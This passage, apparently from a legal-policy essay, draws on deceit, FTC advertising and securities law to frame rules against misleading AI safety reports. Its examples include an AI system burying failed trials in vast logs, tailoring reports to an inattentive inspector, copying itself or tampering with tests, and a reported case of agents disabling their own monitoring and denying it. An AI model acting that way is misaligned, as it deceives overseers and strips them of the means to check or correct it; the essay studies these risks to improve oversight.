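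| Year | Claims on the standard form | Claims per working day | Refunds paid (DKK million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,019 | 26 | 223 |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 45 | 408 |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 56 | 1,476 |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 71 | 4,131 |

The daily rates use the judge's assumption of 230 working days a year. At 71 claims in a day of seven and a half hours, Nielsen had about six minutes for each one. The totals were also implausible, since the disputed claims alone came to 48.7% of all the tax on the brewer Carlsberg's 2014 dividend and 75% of the tax on its 2015 dividend.

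The authority had known for years that its forms did not establish who was entitled to a refund. In 2006 a manager noticed that a French company was claiming more than half the tax on a telephone company's dividend, although another shareholder apparently owned 88.2% of the shares. Officials discussed the trading practices that could produce such a claim, asked for more documents and eventually paid. The authority later simplified its form, requiring less evidence from applicants. In 2012 Nielsen's immediate superior wrote that he did not dare quantify the losses from unjustified refunds.

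Baker's main finding was that the alleged statements had not influenced the authority. Neither the forms nor the payment records stated that the applicant was entitled to the dividend or that a company had withheld tax from the payment. Some agents' cover letters arguably stated that tax had been withheld, but Nielsen paid no attention to cover letters. Baker thought Nielsen would have processed the claims the same way even if the letters had openly described the payments as compensation for a dividend. He did not say that the authority should have spotted a fraud, and he accepted that such an argument is no defence to deceit.

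English courts infer that a false statement influenced its recipient if it was likely to do so, and this inference is particularly strong when the speaker was dishonest. Baker found that the evidence rebutted even the stronger inference. A tribunal that does not consider intent would have only the weaker one, so an overseer with poor procedures would find it even harder to prove its case.

The judgment is more lenient about reliance without conscious thought. Baker accepted the reasoning in the Renault case and saw no reason to limit it to machines. If a form's designers require a tick in a certain box so that applicants will state a particular fact, the tick can induce the approval even when a clerk only checks that it is there and never considers what it means. The authority failed on this point because it gave no evidence that anyone had designed its form with the alleged statements in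 mind. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording what each required entry is meant to establish.

The same authority had more success in New York. In *Skatteforvaltningen v. Markowitz* (2026), the Second Circuit upheld judgments of more than $476 million against two American investors, their wives and their pension plans, over refund claims that also came from Solo Capital's trading. The court read the documents as statements that the plans owned the shares and had paid tax on their dividends. The defendants conceded that both statements were false. The fraud dispute was therefore about whether the two investors had believed them, and the jury found that they had not. Under a belief-induction rule, the investors' beliefs would be irrelevant, and both cases would depend on what the authority believed.

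Baker refused permission to appeal, as Dourou reported in *Denmark Has Until Dec. 12 To Appeal £1.4B Cum-Ex Defeat* (2025). The authority appealed anyway in February 2026, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026), and the hearing is due in March 2027. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm expects the High Court's decision to influence deceit cases in which AI systems carry out financial or administrative decisions.

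If the decision stands, it shows a weakness in rules based on belief: they give the least protection where oversight is worst. Shah compared the Danish system to a street sign inviting people to help themselves. A developer facing a regulator like that could submit repeated false reports without causing anyone to believe them. Requiring belief makes sense in a claim for compensation, because a statement that influences nobody causes no loss, but it makes less sense in a safety rule, because the dangerous system still gets approved. A separate ban on materially false reports would cover these cases whatever the overseer believed.

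### Is it more like error or fraud?

A developer can break a belief-induction rule in good faith. On one view, the rule is therefore closer to Article 48 than to Article 49, and an overseer who had notice should lose. This argument is strong when the developer faces a penalty. The law excuses the carelessness of fraud victims largely because the other side lied to them. If the developer did not lie, both parties may have been careless, and the overseer, whose job is to check, may have been the more careless.

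The analogy is not exact, however, because a state can make an error under Article 48 without being told anything, as when two governments share a false assumption about a river that neither has surveyed. Under a belief-induction rule, the false belief always comes from the system's output, which is closer to Redgrave's statement about his income. Hurd got out of the purchase even though he had been careless and had not proved that Redgrave was dishonest.

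It would therefore be reasonable to decide the approval and the penalty separately. A regulator should be able to withdraw an approval that rested on a false report, however badly it read the report, because otherwise the system would stay in use on the basis of a claim now known to be false. A tribunal deciding whether to fine the developer could consider what information the regulator had. This would give the developer some protection from a negligent regulator without letting it use the negligence to keep the approval.

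The main objection to counting the overseer's fault at all is that it rewards burying the truth. If delivering a fact is enough to put the overseer on notice, a developer benefits from including every damaging fact somewhere in the file and making it hard to find. Even without anyone planning it, a system might learn to write a reassuring summary above an exhaustive log if its training rewarded approvals and penalised omissions. Since the rule does not consider purpose, a tribunal could distinguish that report from an honestly thorough one only by how hard the fact was to find.

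### A hundred hours of logs

Suppose the system attaches logs of 1.5 million words to its report. At 250 words a minute, one inspector would need 100 hours to read them, or two and a half working weeks of uninterrupted reading. The system can easily produce more, and each additional million words adds almost 67 hours. If everything in the logs counted as disclosed, the party writing them would control how much work it takes to find the truth.

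Whether an inspector learns a fact from the logs depends on how long the logs are, how many entries record the fact and how clearly they are worded. Suppose an inspector has ten hours, enough to read a tenth of the logs, and picks passages at random. If a single entry records that 40 trials stopped early, the inspector has a 10% chance of seeing it. If each of the 40 trials has its own entry, and the entries are scattered through the logs, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. The inspector also has to understand the entry. "Trial stopped before scoring" is clear, but "exit 137" may mean nothing to anyone but an engineer.

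Software can reduce the reading time considerably. A keyword search takes seconds, but the inspector has to suspect early stopping before searching for it. Another AI model could summarise the whole file, but the inspector would then depend on the summary, and if the model missed the entries, two outputs would have contributed to the false belief. A tribunal should consider which tools the overseer actually had, since a large developer's safety team may be able to analyse in an hour what a small regulator could not read in a month.

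A good test for disclosure would be whether a competent inspector, with the time and tools available, would probably have found and understood the fact. A reference in the report to the relevant entry would count strongly in the developer's favour. So would a request from the overseer for those particular logs, because the overseer presumably meant to examine them. Two simpler tests create bad incentives. Developers gain from burying a fact if it counts as disclosed once the overseer receives the file, and overseers lose nothing by leaving files unopened if it counts only once somebody reads it.

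By that test, a two-page appendix headed "Trials without scores" would probably count as disclosure, and an entry 900,000 words into a log would not. Even a clear appendix might not correct a misleading headline, a problem that advertising law has dealt with at length. In any case, disclosure would have to be a separate defence, because the rule itself makes no exception for it.

### A false denial about monitoring

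In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). To apply a belief-induction rule, a tribunal would need to know who received that denial and what they already knew. An employee who asked while looking at the altered settings was not deceived. One who asked because something seemed wrong may have been suspicious but unsure, as Zurich was. One who asked as a routine check and then moved on probably believed the answer.

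The tribunal would also need to know what that employee could have checked at the time. If the employee had access to a change log that the agent could not edit, they could have quickly compared it with the agent's answer. OpenAI eventually learned the truth, but that does not mean such a log was available when the agent gave its denial.

A false statement about monitoring raises a further difficulty, because the agent may have disabled the monitoring that would have exposed it. Hurd had the papers and left them unread, so he was arguably to blame for not knowing the truth. An overseer whose monitoring has stopped without its knowledge is more like the buyer of the flat whose seller had covered up the dry rot. It would be unreasonable to hold the missing evidence against that overseer, unless it had a second source that the agent could not tamper with.

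## The reasonable consumer of advertising law

American advertising law judges a message by what it would probably lead a sensible reader to believe, so nobody has to prove what any particular reader did believe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, set out this approach in its *FTC Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if:

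1. it is likely to mislead a consumer;
2. that consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choices or conduct.

The FTC does not have to show that the practice deceived anyone. It also does not have to prove dishonesty, as Commissioner Michael Pertschuk noted in a 1984 FTC decision. A drafter can therefore borrow this standard more easily than the law of deceit. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes the agency's power as preventive rather than punitive. That reason applies equally to a regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system. It gives less support to a large fine, since a developer could be fined even if nobody had formed a false belief.

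### Credulous readers and reasonable ones

Advertising law used to protect almost everyone, however gullible. In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 1944, a cosmetics company had sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream", a make-up foundation advertised as giving youthful skin. Two medical experts testified that nothing known to science could rejuvenate skin. The company replied that no straight-thinking person would believe that a cream could.

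The court held that the law protected "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", and that a claim was unlawful if it merely had the capacity to deceive. The FTC had called no customers as witnesses, but the court found a dermatologist's testimony sufficient. He had said that the average woman, used to hearing about vitamins and hormones, might take the cream for a modern miracle.

James Miller, who became the FTC's chairman in 1981, thought this approach left businesses unsure what they could say. According to Karns (1988), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Evolving Deception Policy*, Miller unsuccessfully lobbied Congress to define deception in the statute. The FTC then adopted the 1983 standard by three votes to two in *Cliffdale Associates* (1984), a case about a valve that supposedly improved a car's fuel economy by 20% or more. The majority said the old test, which was whether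 an ad had a "tendency and capacity" to mislead, was circular. It also pointed out that almost any statement, even a true one, will be misunderstood by some people.

Pertschuk and his colleague Patricia Bailey agreed that the valve's sellers had broken the law, but they rejected the new standard. Both thought "likely" could raise the burden of proof and "reasonably" took protection away from the people fraudsters target. Pertschuk asked whether reasonable consumers buy diamonds from strangers without seeing them. The two dissenters preferred to ask whether a claim could mislead a substantial number of people in its audience, because the FTC could answer that without judging the victims. Bailey also predicted that arguments about reasonableness would bring surveys and experts into even simple cases.

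They also objected to how the majority treated materiality. The 1983 statement equates materiality with injury, which it says exists if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. Pertschuk gave the example of a false fuel-economy figure for a car. A buyer weighs many features, so it may be impossible to show that the false figure changed the decision.

The dissenters were right about the burden of proof. In a 1986 case about land sales, a federal appeals court accepted that each part of the new standard required more proof than the old one. The concern about gullible people is less pressing for AI oversight, because a regulator can select and train its inspectors. Pertschuk's car example is more troubling, because an inspector may weigh dozens of test results before approving a system.

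### The working rules

An advertiser is not responsible for misunderstandings by "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience. The FTC took this limit, which excludes eccentric readings such as the one about Danish pastry, from *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), a case about a supposedly invisible swimming aid.

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a material claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC gives no percentage, but Preston and Richards collected figures from earlier cases. Survey results of 9%, 14% and 15% were enough to support findings of deception in cases about an arthritis remedy, watch prices and Firestone's tyres, while 1.4% was too low for another tyre claim. Later cases typically involved higher figures, such as 62% to 65% in one against Sun Oil.

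Advertisers objected that people misunderstand everything to some extent. In an industry-funded study, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed short television clips to 2,700 people, who got about 30% of the true-or-false questions about the clips wrong. According to Preston and Richards, the industry seemed to want this 30% treated as a baseline, so that if 40% of viewers took a false meaning from an advertisement, only the 10 points above the baseline would count as deception.

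Subtracting a general error rate makes little sense for a safety report, because an average over speeches, editorials and commercials doesn't measure how clear the report could have been. A better baseline would be the error rate for the clearest practical wording of the same facts. If 15% of inspectors misread the actual headline and 12% would misread the clearest alternative, better wording could have reduced the error rate by only three percentage points.

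When a message has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is responsible for the false one. A tribunal following this rule would not need to know which meaning the inspector took, the point on which the investor in *Smith v Chadwick* lost. The FTC also presumes that a meaning is reasonable if the advertiser intended to convey it. A tribunal that ignores intent could not use this presumption and would need other evidence of how inspectors read the words.

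The FTC also considers the net impression of the whole message. Listerine's label put the claim that it killed germs by the millions immediately before a reference to colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this placement implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. If a monitor was off during testing, an AI system's report could create a false impression in the same way by putting "no alarms during testing" next to "the monitor covers all outgoing traffic".

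Accurate text does not necessarily correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. Litton, a microwave oven maker, advertised the results of a survey of service technicians. Fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies that Litton had authorised, but the FTC held that this did not correct the headline's description of the people surveyed. The FTC did accept fine print for a less important qualification, that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand. In *D.L. Blair* (1973), the body of a contest advertisement did correct a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the body to enter.

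If an advertiser addresses a particular group, the FTC judges the advertisement from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. It would judge a prescription-drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and one that promotes a supposed cure to terminally ill people by its effect on them, since they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims.

Courts do not assume that a general audience has specialist knowledge. In *Harsam Distributors, Inc., a Corporation, and Harry Wagonfeld v. Federal Trade Commission*, a label described a product as perfume essence compounded in France. People in the perfume trade might have understood that only the essence came from France, but the court did not expect the average buyer to understand this.

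### Europe's average consumer

European consumer law uses a similar imaginary person, the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a misleading practice is unlawful if it causes this consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The directive has no general rule protecting a significant minority, so a claim that misleads 15% of its readers is probably safer in Europe than in the United States.

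In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer can have ordinary human biases. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers optional insurance at the same time as a loan, and some of the insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority thought that presenting the two contracts together made them look like a single, inseparable offer. It wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures, and fined the bank €4.7 million when the bank would not agree.

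The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. But the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair, as *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains. A national court must find it "duly established" that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the particular circumstances, which Hinrichs and De Hert consider a rather high threshold.

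A tribunal following *Compass Banca* would apply a similar threshold to cases about long AI reports. Steyvers and colleagues found that length raises readers' confidence, but the tribunal would want evidence that it also had this effect on inspectors reading this kind of report. That is a fair requirement before imposing a penalty, but it gives a regulator little protection against a persuasive technique that nobody has studied yet.

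The EU AI Act's own rule on distorted behaviour, Article 5(1)(a), covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

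Because "effect" is an alternative to "objective", a provider could break this rule without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but the grammar leaves unclear whether the word applies to deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, emphasise effect. They describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people, and they recognise that a system can learn to manipulate without its provider intending it. The Commission's proposed amendments to the Act of November 2025 would not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

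A report that led an inspector to approve a dangerous system might well fall under the ban in Article 5(1)(a), since the harm can be to someone other than the person deceived. But if the inspector would have approved the system anyway, the ban would not apply even if the report created a false belief, because the report would not have changed the decision.

### Specifying a reasonable overseer

The FTC's approach to doctors is a good model for AI oversight, because a safety report also has a known audience. A tribunal could judge the whole report by what a competent inspector would understand, as it might for facts buried in logs. The rule should specify that inspector's resources as well as their training:

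| Feature | What the rule should specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The training that the job requires | Knows that a trial without a score is not a pass, but does not know the developer's error codes |
| Time | The hours that the official procedure allows | Four hours for each report |
| Tools | The software that the overseer's office provides | Keyword search, but no AI model to summarise logs |
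| Access | The records that the overseer can open | The report and its appendices, but not the developer's servers |

These details should come from a procedure that the overseer publishes in advance, not from what one inspector happened to do. The developer then knows what kind of reader to write for. An overseer might publish very low requirements for how carefully its inspectors must read, which would make almost every report misleading. The clerk in the Danish tax case had about six minutes for each claim, and an inspector with six minutes would read little more than a report's headline. A drafter could prevent this by setting a minimum, such as enough time to read the whole report once, excluding any attached logs.

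A competent member of the invented inspection panel who had four hours and a duty to read the whole report would reach the appendix about the 40 unfinished trials. The appendix would work like the text in *D.L. Blair*, and the report would not be deceptive, even though the chair came away with a false belief. If the procedure let members sign after reading a one-page summary, many competent members would stop at the headline, and the report would be deceptive even if all four members had happened to read the appendix.

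The missing trials would also have to be material. The FTC generally presumes that safety claims are material, but it considers evidence to the contrary, and the developer might have some. If the system never copied itself in 200 completed trials, the true rate of self-copying is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 160 completed trials, the limit is about 1.9%. If a power cut stopped the other 40, few inspectors would change their decision because of that difference.

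But if those trials stopped because the system had interfered with the test environment, it might have copied itself in any of them. In the worst case, it would have copied itself in 40 of 200 trials, or 20%. An appendix that counted the unfinished trials without explaining why they stopped could therefore leave out the most important fact.

A reasonable-overseer standard would not help with the panel's software monitor, which has no judgement to assess. The better test for the monitor is still whether correct figures would have changed its output.

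### When the audience is one person

An advertisement may reach millions of people, so it makes sense to ask whether it would mislead a significant minority of them. A safety report may have only one reader, in which case the proportion misled is either 0% or 100%. On a four-member panel, one misled member is 25%, which exceeds the 15% that was enough in the case about Firestone's tyres. Applied literally to such small audiences, the rule would count almost every individual mistake against the system, including mistakes as unreasonable as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

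A drafter could fix this by asking what share of a hypothetical population of competent inspectors the report would mislead. European law already treats its average consumer as hypothetical. The developer could estimate the share by testing the report on a sample of inspectors, and the actual panel's beliefs would be just more evidence. The estimate would often be rough, because few people may be qualified to inspect the most advanced systems. If 2 of 12 test readers misunderstood a report, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 48%.

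The main objection is that this would excuse a system that exploits one inspector's known weakness. Suppose a system has sent 50 reports to one inspector, who never opens attachments. The inspector asked awkward questions when failed tests were listed in the main text but approved reports that put them in an attachment, so the system now always uses an attachment. If 95% of competent inspectors open attachments, the report passes the test, although it reliably misleads the only person who checks the system. Pertschuk had a similar worry about sellers who specialise in weakening the defences of normally cautious people.

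The AI Act does not fill this gap, because Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting only those vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and a habit of ignoring attachments would not count. A tribunal could instead treat the inspector as a target group of one, much as the FTC considers the effect of a supposed cure on terminally ill people. But the standard would then incorporate all of the inspector's bad habits, and the regulator would have less reason to correct them.

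American law has a narrower exception that a drafter could adapt. In a passage that the FTC cites, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats a fact as material if the speaker knows that the particular recipient is likely to consider it important because of their own peculiarities. A similar exception for known reading habits would cover the inspector who ignores attachments, but it would depend on what the speaker knew, which is awkward to establish for an AI system.

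An investigator with access to the system could avoid that question by changing the recipient and comparing the reports. If the system puts failed tests in the main text for other inspectors but in an attachment for this one, it is tailoring its reports. Tailoring can be harmless, since some people prefer short summaries. The tribunal should therefore also require that the tailored report left this inspector with a less accurate view than the usual version would have. If both conditions are met, the tribunal should judge the report by its effect on this inspector. If the system writes the same report for everyone, the regulator should address the inspector's habit through training or by adding a second reader.

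## The reasonable investor of securities law

A report on an AI system's safety tests is more like a company prospectus than a mouthwash label. It is long and technical, mixes results with forecasts, and qualifies many of its claims. Securities law regularly deals with such documents, and it expects its hypothetical reader, the reasonable investor, to read the qualifications along with the headlines and to know that a forecast can turn out wrong. The FTC can also assume an expert reader when an advertisement targets experts, but securities law offers much more guidance on opinions, hedges and silence.

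How easily a drafter can borrow from securities law depends on the provision. Rule 10b-5, the general American ban on securities fraud, requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive investors or was reckless. But Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling securities to the public, makes the company liable even for innocent errors.

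### The total mix of information

The usual test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the vote left out important facts. The statement included a bank's opinion that the terms were fair, but not a later letter in which the bank valued the warrants in the deal (rights to buy National's shares) at about $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%.

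The appeal court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low and held that an omitted fact is material only if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when voting. In other words, a reasonable investor must be likely to see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Nobody has to show that disclosure would have changed the vote.

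That largely answers Commissioner Pertschuk's worry about car buyers who weigh many features at once. An inspector weighing 60 test results could say that one of them would have mattered, even if she could not honestly say that it would have changed the decision. The Court also resolved doubts in favour of shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into a proxy statement. This reason does not depend on dishonesty, so it applies equally to a developer whose system writes its own safety report.

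The Court objected to a lower threshold because frightened managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The objection is even stronger for AI systems, which can produce large amounts of trivial information with almost no effort.

Looking at the total mix can also help the speaker. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it prominently disclosed National's stake in TSC, its five nominees to the board and the president's job at National. Because of those disclosures, the Court did not treat the omission as obviously important. It also refused to assume that shareholders would read only the "bottom line" of the bank's opinion, whereas advertising law often assumes that people read only the headline.

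In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on both its probability and its significance. By the same reasoning, a 1% chance that an AI system copies itself could be material when a 30% chance that it responds slowly is not. In 2011 the Court rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of harm matter only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*. A rise from 2 to 7 copying attempts in 200 trials is not statistically significant by the usual convention, but a reasonable inspector would probably want to know about it.

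### Opinions and the basis for them

Safety reports contain many judgements, such as that a test was hard enough or a risk is acceptable. The Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading authority on such statements. Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. In its registration statement, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued under section 11 and expressly disclaimed any allegation of fraud.

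The Court first held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Kagan imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has released a better one. Her statement is false, but it would be true if she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, because she would be admitting that she could be mistaken.

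An opinion contains a false statement of fact if the speaker does not hold it, or if it includes an untrue supporting fact. For example, a chief executive might say she believes her company's televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, her statement about the technology is false even if she believes it.

An opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement will usually assume that the company consulted a lawyer, so the opinion may mislead them if the company consulted nobody or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could give its opinion without mentioning those doubts, even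 if they proved to be correct.

Finally, a court must read the opinion fairly and in context, considering nearby hedges, disclaimers and conflicting information, and the customs of the industry. Investors can expect more care from a formal filing than from a casual remark, but they cannot pick out one confident sentence and ignore the warnings around it. Omnicare had disclosed that several states had taken action against drug manufacturers over payments to pharmacies. The pension funds pointed out that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned about a particular contract. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare should have disclosed that warning.

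Suppose an AI system's report says, "I believe the self-copying test was adequate." The result under *Omnicare* would depend on the facts behind that sentence:

| Facts behind the opinion | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The system checked the test against a recognised standard, but later research exposed a flaw in the standard | Not misleading |
| The report adds "because all 200 trials finished", but 40 did not | False supporting fact |
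| The system never checked the test against anything | Misleading if inspectors would expect a check |
| The system's files contain the safety team's finding that the test was too easy | Misleading unless the report discloses the finding |
| One of seven reviewers had minor doubts about the test | Not misleading |

The bare rule leads to a different result in the first case. If the inspector came to believe that the test was adequate, and it was not, the output caused a false belief. Under that rule, any forecast that someone believed would become deceptive if it proved wrong, however good the grounds for it. *Omnicare* avoids this by focusing on what the opinion implies about its basis. A tribunal can usually check that implication against the system's logs, so a drafter could sensibly adopt this part of the decision almost unchanged.

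The reasoning also applies without intent to deceive. Justice Scalia wanted to limit liability for omissions to speakers who intended to deceive, as the common law did. The majority rejected that limit because section 11 applies whatever the company's state of mind, and used the common law only as a guide to how reasonable people understand opinions.

Insincerity is harder to apply to an AI system because it requires a finding about what the system believed. A drafter could probably leave it out, since an insincere opinion will usually conflict with information the system has, and the omission test would then cover it. The Court considered a speaker who states an opinion without believing it when the opinion happens to be correct. It decided that section 11 would not impose liability, because such a statement is unlikely to harm anyone. Chen and colleagues' definition could count the same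 statement as deceptive, because the definition does not require a false belief. The Court's approach seems better for a safety rule.

There are two complications. First, the Court relied partly on the fact that a company knows much more about its business than investors do, so investors have to assume that it has grounds for its opinions. An overseer with access to the same logs as the system has less reason to assume this. Second, some systems may write "I believe" before almost everything. Overseers will then learn to ignore the phrase, and a fair reading would have to treat many of the system's opinions as plain statements of fact.

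In 2016 the Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* to investors' claims against Sanofi. The company had expressed optimism about its drug Lemtrada without disclosing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was concerned about its single-blind trials, in which either the patients or the researchers know who is receiving which treatment. The court affirmed the dismissal of the claims, partly because sophisticated investors would expect the FDA to discuss trial design with a manufacturer. AI testing has few customs as settled, so a developer would find it harder to argue that every competent inspector expected undisclosed criticism.

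### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements of material fact and also forbids leaving out facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company that had allegedly left out a fact without making any other statement misleading. Macquarie's subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

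Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, a regulation that requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such a breach is not enough under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing about the cake.

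Moab and the US government replied that investors know companies must disclose important trends, so when a filing mentions none, they assume there are none. The Court rejected this argument because accepting it would leave the words "statements made" with no effect and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure. It would also make part of section 11 redundant, since that section separately covers failures to state required facts.

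None of these reasons applies to a belief-induction rule, which has different wording and does not require fraud. Suppose a regulator's form has a section for trials that ended without a score, and the system leaves it blank. An inspector who knows the form would assume there were none. The blank section is part of an output and causes a false belief, so Moab's argument should succeed here.

If a system files no report at all, the rule has no output to cover, and it would be simpler to punish the failure to file. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can still do this for breaches of Item 303 without having to show that the silence misled anyone.

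*Macquarie* left open when a statement is incomplete enough to be a half-truth. The law professor Donald Langevoort (2025) relates half-truths to what psychologists call paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Langevoort's *Half Truths* (1999) argues that the inferences a reader may fairly draw depend on how much candour the reader can expect from that speaker in that setting. A company's publicity for customers, for instance, may not justify the same inferences as a document written for investors. Similarly, an inspector should infer less from "all tests passed" in a message to an engineer than from the same words in a safety report.

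Langevoort's *Disasters and Disclosures* (2019) criticised courts for making the duty to disclose a risk depend on whether the company had already said enough to put that kind of risk "in play". Applied to AI, that approach would make a system that never mentions self-copying safer from liability than one that mentions it briefly. An overseer can prevent this by asking about each serious risk, since the system then has to address it or obviously leave the question unanswered.

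A January 2026 ruling adds another reason to ask specific questions. According to *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026), the appeal court upheld the dismissal of investors' claims against the financial company Alliance Data, because a statement is not a half-truth if the omitted information is at a different "level of generality". The headline "no successful self-copying in 200 trials" is about as specific as the missing fact that 40 trials stopped early. "Our testing was rigorous" is much more general, so a developer might escape liability by using it instead. Investors can perhaps discount vague boasts. A safety regulator should refuse them, because accepting them would give developers a reason to remove useful details from their reports.

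### Facts that were technically available

A defendant in a securities case may raise the truth-on-the-market defence, arguing that investors already knew the truth, so a false statement could not have affected the share price. Investors can have learned the truth from someone other than the speaker, but a copy of it in some public file is not enough.

In *Limitations of the “Truth on the Market” Defense*, Mustokoff and Mazzeo (2026), who both represent investors, describe two appeals from 2025 in which the defence failed. In one, investors accused Johnson & Johnson of concealing asbestos in its talc products. The company argued that the bad news that later lowered its share price was already public. The Third Circuit replied that a report can give the market new information by assembling and explaining scattered public facts. A $4.69 billion jury verdict was also news, although the trial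 evidence was "technically public". The truth cancels out a misleading statement only if it reaches the public with enough intensity and credibility, and a denial from the company can weaken its effect.

The other case concerned Zillow's business of buying and reselling houses. An analyst's report showed that Zillow was listing many houses for less than it had paid. Zillow argued that this information was already public, but the Ninth Circuit found that it had not been widely discussed or accessible before the report.

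This defence fits the invented panel poorly. In a share market, a few traders who read the appendix about the 40 unfinished trials could correct the price for everyone else. The panel's second member read it, but that did not correct the chair's belief. The defence would work only if the second member had told the chair before the vote, and then the chair would not have held the false belief anyway.

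The buried-facts doctrine is more useful because it concerns the document itself. In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that a disclosure is inadequate if the document obscures it, for example by hiding it in a mass of text or scattering related facts so that a reasonable shareholder would not see how they fit together. The doctrine can apply without proof that anyone hid the facts on purpose.

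The panel's appendix would probably pass if it was short and clearly headed, because a reasonable investor reads a document as a whole. The result would be different if the report spread the 40 trials over five appendices and marked each trial with an error code, because few readers would add them up, even with every fact disclosed.

Information outside the document counts for less. In a case about a 1992 shareholder vote, the Second Circuit upheld a finding that International Paper's proxy statement was misleading about its environmental record. The company argued that the total mix included its other filings and press reports, but the court was reluctant to count material the company had not sent to voters. Similarly, a developer should not be able to correct a misleading safety report by pointing to a log on its own server. As a remedy, the trial court ordered International Paper to resubmit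 the proposal to shareholders the following year. A regulator might likewise repeat an approval that rested on a misleading report.

### A presumption built on a market price

A private investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove reliance, but most people who trade shares have never read the company's statements. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a company publicly denied merger talks that were in fact under way. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public claimed that the denials had kept the price too low. The Supreme Court allowed them a presumption of reliance, which treats reliance as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

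Four conditions apply, as the Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014) restated them:

1. the false statement was public;
2. it was material;
3. the shares traded in an efficient market;
4. the investor traded after the statement and before the truth came out.

In an efficient market, the price reflects public information, including false information. Someone who trusts the price therefore relies indirectly on the false statement. The Court also reasoned that it would be unrealistic to make each investor prove what they would have done if the company had told the truth, and that thousands of individual inquiries would make a class action impossible.

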